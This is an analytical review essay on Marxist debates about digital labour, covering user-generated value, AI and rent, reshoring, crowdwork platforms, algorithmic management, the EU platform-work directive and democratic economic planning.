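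The example of the intern is a good reply to anyone who thinks labour needs a wage. Lange's sentence about robots seems to imply something like this view, which would exclude users as well as robots. But Graham-Leigh's objection is mainly about what users do, and the example answers it less well, because interns do tasks a manager gives them, while Facebook users chat with their friends. The survey comparison fits people who only scroll, whose behaviour the company observes. It fits people who post much less well, because their posts, unlike survey answers, entertain other users, and without those posts there would be nothing to put the advertisements next to.

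Even for people who post, it is doubtful that the platform's revenue is new value. Suppose a shoe company makes €20 of surplus value and pays a platform €5 for advertising. Bruce Robinson and John Michael Roberts, two of the critics Sørensen discusses, would say that the €5 is part of the €20. Sørensen would say that users have added value of their own. The difference matters for Lange's argument, because billions of unpaid users could offset a falling rate of profit, perhaps considerably, but only if Sørensen is right. The platform's accounts would show €5 in either case. When Adam Arvidsson and Elanor Colleoni divided Facebook's profit by its number of users, they got 70 cents per user per year, which hardly suggests extreme exploitation. Fuchs replied that profits do not measure value directly, which is orthodox Marx but removes the most obvious way to check the claim that users create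 value.

The case that users create value is stronger for AI training than for social media. Daum cites the researchers Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler, who observe that the buyer of a voice assistant also supplies it with training data and unpaid feedback. If customers didn't provide these corrections, the company would have to pay more workers like the data cleaners and page raters in Wajcman's essay to make them, so here the unpaid activity replaces paid work.

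### What AI can do now

In December 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Daum borrowed the phrase "learned idiots" to describe AI systems as gifted in one field and useless outside it. This is no longer true. In 2026 the same language model can write software, prove mathematical theorems and answer customers' questions, though such models are still better at some tasks than at others.

Two of his economic claims are also out of date. He expected Google's data to give it and its AI company DeepMind a lead that nobody could close for years, but OpenAI became a leading AI company without a search engine or social network of its own. He also thought that AI served mainly to predict what people would buy next, whereas AI companies now sell writing and programming done by AI. This weakens the link between AI and platform users, since people who had never used the companies' products wrote much of the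 text that language models learned from.

Daum's question of who should own the technology is unaffected. He wanted a public research institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to make data and platforms available to everyone, and the case for that is if anything stronger when AI can do more. The comparison with the assembly line also still holds, as Gnisa's chapter on Uber illustrates.

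Wajcman doubted that online systems could convey all of a professional's practical expertise, and saw a "huge chasm" between the claims made for sociable robots and what they could do. Both remarks were repeated in the 2022 English edition of Butollo and Nuss. The gap has since narrowed a great deal in conversation, as chatbots can now talk fluently and at length about almost any subject. But Wajcman's objection that a robot offers only the appearance of empathy would hold however convincing it became, because talking to people is not the same as caring for them.

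She also expected people and machines to work best together. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women supports this for radiologists. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) found that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. But the trial did not test AI alone, and it does not support her claim that human beings will *always* have something to add. Her warnings about biased systems and about the few corporations that own the computing power do not depend on the machines being weak. Her remark that artificial neural networks learn differently from people does not depend on this either, although we can infer little from it about which jobs they can take over.

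### Pasquinelli on AI and rent

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher of science in Venice, has developed a Marxist theory of AI that takes language models into account. In *Theorien der Automatisierung von der industriellen Fabrik bis zu KI-Plattformen* ("Theories of Automation from the Industrial Factory to AI Platforms"), Pasquinelli (2024) starts from an idea of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines. In Babbage's account, managers first divide a job into simple steps, and engineers then build a machine that copies them. Pasquinelli thinks AI does the same with mental work on a much larger scale.

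In his Deutscher Memorial Prize lecture, *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) argues that the rate of profit falls as AI replaces workers, but may rise again if new jobs create more surplus value, until AI has saturated the market. This cycle is more realistic than the decline Lange describes, but a formula that allows the rate to fall, rise and fall again does not predict very much.

Pasquinelli is more original on where AI companies' profits come from. He regards them largely as *rent*, income from controlling something that others need, in this case the collective knowledge that the models have absorbed. On this view, nobody has to work out how much value each user created, and the writers of old books count as much as people on Facebook. But rent requires a barrier that keeps competitors out. Several companies now sell comparable models and others give theirs away, so the barrier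 is more likely to be the cost of computing power than a monopoly on knowledge. Pasquinelli also calls this rent volatile.

The lecture also emphasizes "model collapse", the decline in quality that researchers observed when they trained models on the output of other models. Pasquinelli thinks it is making language models' results increasingly inconsistent. The effect is real under those conditions, but developers can select their training data, and the progress of models in 2026 is hard to reconcile with a general decline.

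His remark about tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge, has held up better. He says workers already have to buy tokens to do their jobs, and so pay to automate part of their own work. Sevignani's users gave up their data in exchange for a free service, whereas a programmer with an AI subscription may be giving the company both money and data.

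## Production networks, platform work and democratic planning

Butollo's own chapter is about digital networks and the division of work between countries. In a PROKLA article on the same subject, *Kein Ende globalisierter Wertschöpfung* ("No End to Globalised Value Creation"), Butollo (2020) disputes the popular forecast that digital factories will bring manufacturing home from low-wage countries (*reshoring*). Its proponents expect automation to make wages matter less and flexible machines to make personalised products cheap, so that firms gain from being near their customers. Sigmar Gabriel, then Germany's economics minister, wrote in 2015 that low wages alone would no longer decide where industry goes.

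### Why production is not coming home

Butollo thinks that automation has the opposite effect. German factories have already automated so much that few big leaps remain, while firms in poorer countries can now buy established technology fairly cheaply. Suppose that a part takes one hour of work in Germany, at €40 an hour, and three hours in an eastern European plant, at €12 an hour. The eastern plant then halves its hours:

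before: €40 in Germany, 3 × €12 = €36 in eastern Europe

after: €40 in Germany, 1.5 × €12 = €18 in eastern Europe

The saving from moving production east grows from €4 to €22, minus the cost of the machines. Butollo's clearest real example is the car industry, whose eastern European plants have become about as automated as those in Germany, partly under pressure from the brand companies.

The argument holds only if automation stops well short of the factory without people. If both plants needed just six minutes per part, labour would cost €4 in Germany and €1.20 in eastern Europe, and freight could easily use up the €2.80 difference. Butollo gives reasons to expect this limit, including the cost of investment and the importance of human skill, but his case still depends on a prediction about what machines will be able to do.

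Butollo's second argument is that logistics lets companies respond quickly to customers without making anything nearby. Amazon analyses its users' data to predict what they will order, and sends goods to local warehouses in advance. Foxconn and Flextronics, which make electronics for the big brands, have long produced the hardware in Asia and configured it at hubs near the buyers. Butollo expects truly personalised production to remain a feature of premium goods, and standardised mass production to stay dominant.

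The networks connect information about orders, stocks and deliveries, and his examples suggest that control goes to whoever can see all of it. On Alibaba's platform, tiny firms advertise products they make in very small numbers, and local workshops produce more only if demand picks up on social media. The workshops own their machines but depend on Alibaba to find out what will sell. This speed may be hard on workers. Brondino, Gaddi and Garbellini (2025), in *Technical progress, organisational innovations and labour intensity*, argue that digital technology combined with lean production in global supply chains makes work more intense, as Moody found inside American plants.

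Butollo expects some production to become more regional because of trade conflicts, exchange rates and local product standards. This mostly means building factories in the growing Asian markets to supply customers there. Workers in Germany's export industries therefore have reason to expect more relocation, and German carmakers have expanded production in China for Chinese buyers.

### How crowdwork platforms manage people they never meet

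Crowdwork looks like the extreme case of a global network, since nobody has to ship anything. Christine Gerber's chapter is about how platforms organise this work, and *Entgrenzung in der digitalen Onlinearbeit am Beispiel von Crowdwork* ("The Dissolving Boundaries of Digital Online Work"; Gerber and Krzywdzinski 2019) covers the same subject. The two researchers studied 15 German and American platforms. They conducted 18 interviews with platform staff and 14 with crowdworkers, and followed discussions on five platforms' forums.

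Platforms for small tasks, such as sorting images or testing apps, split a client's job into pieces that take seconds or minutes. Many people work on the pieces at once, without any contact with each other. They are paid per piece, often a few cents. Some German platforms say they use the legal minimum wage as a guide by having their own staff time each new task and then recommending a matching price to the client.

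The interviews suggest that workers still usually earn less than the minimum wage. For example, if the staff member needs three minutes for a task and the target is €9 an hour, the rate is 45 cents per task. A crowdworker who needs four minutes per task, and spends ten minutes of every hour finding tasks and correcting mistakes, completes 12.5 tasks and earns €5.63 an hour.

Rankings then keep people active. Almost all the small-task platforms in the study ranked workers only on the past three or four weeks, so anyone who stopped for longer lost access to better tasks. Workers could not fall back on an earlier reputation during an illness. One app tester described leaving a party because a job had come in. Another crowdworker said she valued the work because nobody told her what to do or when. Both accounts can be right, because the platform gives no orders but offers less to people who stay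 away.

Platforms for design or programming rely more on rewards. Many run contests that pay only the winners, so most entrants work for nothing. Members can also collect points for commenting on other people's entries or reporting plagiarism, which gives the platform free quality control. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, explains that such game-like rewards matter to platforms because platforms often act as intermediaries for independent contractors. *Selling the Self* (2025) describes how platform workers come to feel like entrepreneurs while the platform's control over them increases.

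Piece wages are old, and Marx already observed that they make much supervision unnecessary, because workers who want to earn more push themselves. Gerber and Krzywdzinski also see platform work as a continuation of decades of outsourcing and performance pay. They think the new element is that workers face software instead of a firm. In *Brave New Digital Work?* (2019), they add that this apparently neutral technology hides the power relations behind it.

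The study also found that the platforms were less global than one might expect. Only one of the 15 had a truly global workforce, and most drew their clients and workers mainly from their home country. Language and prejudice were both barriers. A design platform reported that American clients liked to say an Italian or a German had drawn their logo.

Fourteen interviews with workers cannot establish typical earnings, and the platforms helped find some of the interviewees. The fieldwork dates from 2017 and 2018. AI can now sort images, transcribe recordings and write short product descriptions, so some of these jobs may disappear before anyone improves them.

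### Uber and the measurement of feelings

The German subtitle of Felix Gnisa's chapter on platforms as a machine system refers to the "subsumption of communication", which Uber illustrates well. In a traditional taxi office, passengers, drivers and a dispatcher talk to one another. Uber first puts its app between them, so every request has to pass through it. It then changes the communication itself. The app picks the driver, proposes the route, sets the fare and records the trip, and the passenger gives a rating that can lead to the driver losing access to work. Uber therefore controls the job even though it doesn't own the car. Graham-Leigh calls Gnisa's account of this detailed monitoring "chilling".

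*The Machine System of Digital Labor Platforms* (2023) compares platforms to Marx's machine, which consists of a motor, a transmission mechanism and a tool, and treats the algorithm as the transmission. The comparison fits the way one system can coordinate thousands of people who never see a foreman. But drivers, unlike looms attached to a drive belt, can refuse trips or log off, and some have learned to trick the app.

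According to *Algorithmic Management*, ride-hailing platforms such as Uber are among the few examples of highly automated management, while elsewhere people and algorithms mostly manage together. The comparison with a machine system therefore fits Uber better than it fits work in general.

Phoebe Moore writes about "agile" work, a method from software development in which teams work in short cycles and keep revising their plans. Her 2018 article on the same subject in the journal Body & Society, *Tracking Affective Labour for Agility in the Quantified Workplace*, describes an experiment at a company that fitted tracking devices to its workers' computers and bodies. When a firm keeps reorganising, its employees have to cope with the uncertainty and stay cheerful, which is work that no job description mentions. Moore argues that the tracking let management follow how the workers coped.

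Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch around 1900, wanted to know how they moved. Moore argues that managers now also want to know how workers feel. Graham-Leigh quotes her prediction that tracking will "create anxiety, burnout and overwork". A single company is thin evidence for such a general prediction. The devices also don't measure feelings directly, since a fast pulse may come from stress or from climbing stairs. That makes them less useful to managers, but hardly less unpleasant for employees whose managers trust the readings.

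### The EU directive on platform work

The European Union adopted a directive on platform work in October 2024 and gave its member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers platform work in the EU, wherever the platform is based, and directly addresses several of these practices.

If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls somebody's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. This matters most for people like Gnisa's drivers, because employees have a right to the minimum wage, paid holidays and sick pay, and self-employed drivers don't.

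Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. If an automated system refuses payment, or supports that decision, the worker can demand written reasons. This rule responds to one of the worst practices in Gerber and Krzywdzinski's study, where some platforms let clients reject finished work without paying or explaining. But the rule may not cover a client who rejects a design without any automated help. The directive also does not forbid rankings that expire after three weeks, and it sets no minimum piece rate for people who really are self-employed.

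The rules also bar platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, and require them to give workers a way to communicate privately with one another. The second requirement responds to a weakness in the forums that platforms run themselves. *Community building on crowdwork platforms* (Gerber 2021) found that these forums made workers less isolated, but mainly shifted management tasks, such as helping newcomers, onto them. None of the forums seemed to increase workers' power.

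The ban on emotional data would not help the employees in Moore's article, because their company was not a platform. The EU's AI Act also covers ordinary workplaces and forbids AI systems that infer emotions there, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that only records heart rates may still avoid the Act's ban, but would have to comply with data protection law.

### Skill and democracy at work

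In 1970, the sociologists Horst Kern and Michael Schumann argued that automation splits the workforce into a skilled minority and a majority with simpler, duller jobs. Frigga Haug's "Automation and Qualification" project group later studied automated workplaces and came to a more hopeful conclusion. When a machine runs by itself, workers have to prevent and deal with breakdowns, so they need to understand the whole process, whereas their predecessors could manage with a few practised movements. Firms therefore needed workers who thought for themselves but still expected them to follow orders, and the group saw a possible opening for workers in that contradiction.

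Pfeiffer's finding about informal know-how in assembly plants supports Haug's view, while the display-guided workplaces that Lamberth describes are evidence against it. Automation seems to raise or lower skill depending on whether the company builds knowledge into the machine or leaves it with the operator.

A rise in average skill can also hide job losses. If a factory replaces ten machinists with two technicians, its workforce becomes more skilled on average but has eight fewer people. And software may take over fault diagnosis, the task on which the group based its optimism.

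Software development is a good example of Nadine Müller's idea that democracy at work is a productive force, because programmers often discover what a program should do only while writing it. A manager therefore can't specify everything in advance, and a team that decides for itself may well produce better software.

Employers, however, can get much of the benefit of workplace democracy without the democracy. An agile team may decide how to spend the next two weeks while its managers decide what the product is for, who owns it and whether the team will exist next year. Moore's account of agile work describes what this limited freedom can feel like. Most firms have also not adopted full democracy, though they have had plenty of time to do so if it were profitable. This suggests either that democracy raises output less than Müller's title implies or that owners will give up some profit to stay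 in charge, and a Marxist would expect the latter.

### Planning with computers

*Democratising the forces of re/production* (Schaupp 2023) cites Schaupp's chapter with Georg Jochum on democratic planning for two ideas. One is to turn the systems that now monitor workers into a "feedback infrastructure" that people would use to coordinate their own work. The other is to attach a forecast of ecological effects to every economic option citizens discuss.

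A small example shows what planners would have to do. Suppose that a unit of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity to make, a unit of electricity takes 0.2 units of steel, and households want 90 units of electricity. With *E* for total electricity and *S* for total steel:

*E* = 0.5*S* + 90

*S* = 0.2*E*

The solution is *E* = 100 and *S* = 20. A real economy needs a vast number of such equations, but in 1967 the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that computers could solve them and get better results than markets. The harder problem is where the numbers 0.5, 0.2 and 90 come from.

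Friedrich Hayek, the liberal economist, argued in 1945 that no central office could collect this knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. In his view, market prices let people act on it without anyone gathering it. A feedback infrastructure partly answers this objection. A sensor can show at once that a steelworks is using 0.6 units of electricity instead of 0.5, and the workers there can respond without waiting for a ministry. But it can't measure how much electricity an untried process would need, or whether people would like a product that doesn't exist yet.

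Factories also have an incentive to overstate their needs. A steelworks that needs 0.5 units may ask for 0.6 to give itself an easier year, as Soviet factory managers notoriously did. Schaupp points out that workers already manipulate algorithms to slow their work down, and he sees no reason why this would stop under a democratic plan. He expects people to fight over the measurements. This is honest, but it weakens the case for feedback, since better sensors are of limited use when the people being measured have a reason to distort the data. Schaupp proposes no rule that would give factories an incentive to report accurately.

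Schaupp has a better answer to who decides on the 90 units. Markets respond only to the wishes of people who can pay, and ordinary workplace democracy leaves out neighbours who breathe the smoke. He points to climate assemblies, which could bring workers from the affected firms together with outsiders. The assemblies would draw on forecasts from climate science but set the limits themselves. This would take a lot of time. An assembly that gave ten minutes to each of 10,000 products would sit for almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 full working weeks. Zeitschrift Luxemburg, the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's magazine, puts the problem well when it asks how planners can avoid both authoritarian rigidity and endless, exhausting negotiation.

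A mixed system might need fewer decisions. *Ökobilanz und kybernetische Wirtschaftsplanung* ("Life-Cycle Assessment and Cybernetic Economic Planning") combines some central planning with fairly autonomous firms. For example, an assembly could set total carbon dioxide emissions and leave the choice of products to others. This is more practical, but the firms would still need a reason to use resources well.

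Schaupp also criticises other advocates of digital planning who take Walmart or Amazon as a model. He objects that these companies distribute goods but do not produce them, so the model leaves the organisation of work unchanged. He also thinks that planners neglect care. He cites an estimate that care makes up 64% of all work in Germany, and unpaid care alone 56%. On this estimate, a plan that covered only paid production would miss more than half of the work people do.

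### Class struggle and the pandemic

Wimmer found nothing in the collection about how people could organise or resist from below, and wished the contributors had used Marx's political journalism, which dealt with the conflicts of its day, as well as his economic theory.

Haug does identify a source of strength, since a technician who alone can restart the line is in a good position to bargain. But technicians may not organise, and if they do, it may not be on behalf of the eight machinists who left. Müller describes a goal. Wimmer's objection is most serious for Jochum and Schaupp, because they propose replacing the market and so need to explain who would do it against the owners' resistance.

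Schaupp's later paper largely accepts this. He writes that a planned ecological economy, if it comes, will result from social conflicts rather than from better technology or scientific arguments, and he names strikes in care work and the climate movement as places to look for such conflicts. Stojanović (2022), in *Von Ökonomiekritik zum Primat sozialer Kämpfe in modernen Planungsdebatten* ("From the Critique of Economics to the Primacy of Social Struggles in Modern Planning Debates"), similarly gives struggles priority over technology. More recently, Literaturforum im Brecht-Haus' *Demokratische Planwirtschaft als Alternative zum Kapitalismus?* (2026) announces an evening on *Creative Construction*, a new two-volume work whose subjects include the political conditions for democratic planning.

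Gerber and Krzywdzinski found crowdworkers who formed networks to "like" one another's entries, or who ignored the rankings and moved to another platform when tasks ran short. These tactics help workers cope, but a platform can withstand them. The metalworkers' union IG Metall achieved something more lasting by helping to draw up a code of conduct that condemns arbitrary refusals to pay. Eight German platforms accepted it. In *Black box or hidden abode?*, Moore and Joyce report considerable resistance by workers and unions to platform management, and argue that people can understand and contest it like any other kind of management.

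Graham-Leigh wanted a new assessment of the balance of forces after the pandemic. Such an assessment would change little in Haug's chapter, which covers research from decades earlier. It could have helped Müller, because the lockdowns sent millions of office workers home and showed how much they could do without a manager present. For Jochum and Schaupp, the pandemic was mostly a missed opportunity. PROKLA lists the pandemic, the financial crisis and growing awareness of climate change among the reasons the left began to discuss planning again.

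Butollo's chapter may have needed the update most. Even his PROKLA article appeared in March 2020, just before shortages of masks and then computer chips gave governments a new reason to want factories at home. He mentioned trade wars as a force for regional production, but neither of the arguments he answered was about security of supply. A government that pays a chipmaker to build in Germany has already accepted the higher costs, so his comparison of wages and productivity can't show that the factory will go elsewhere.
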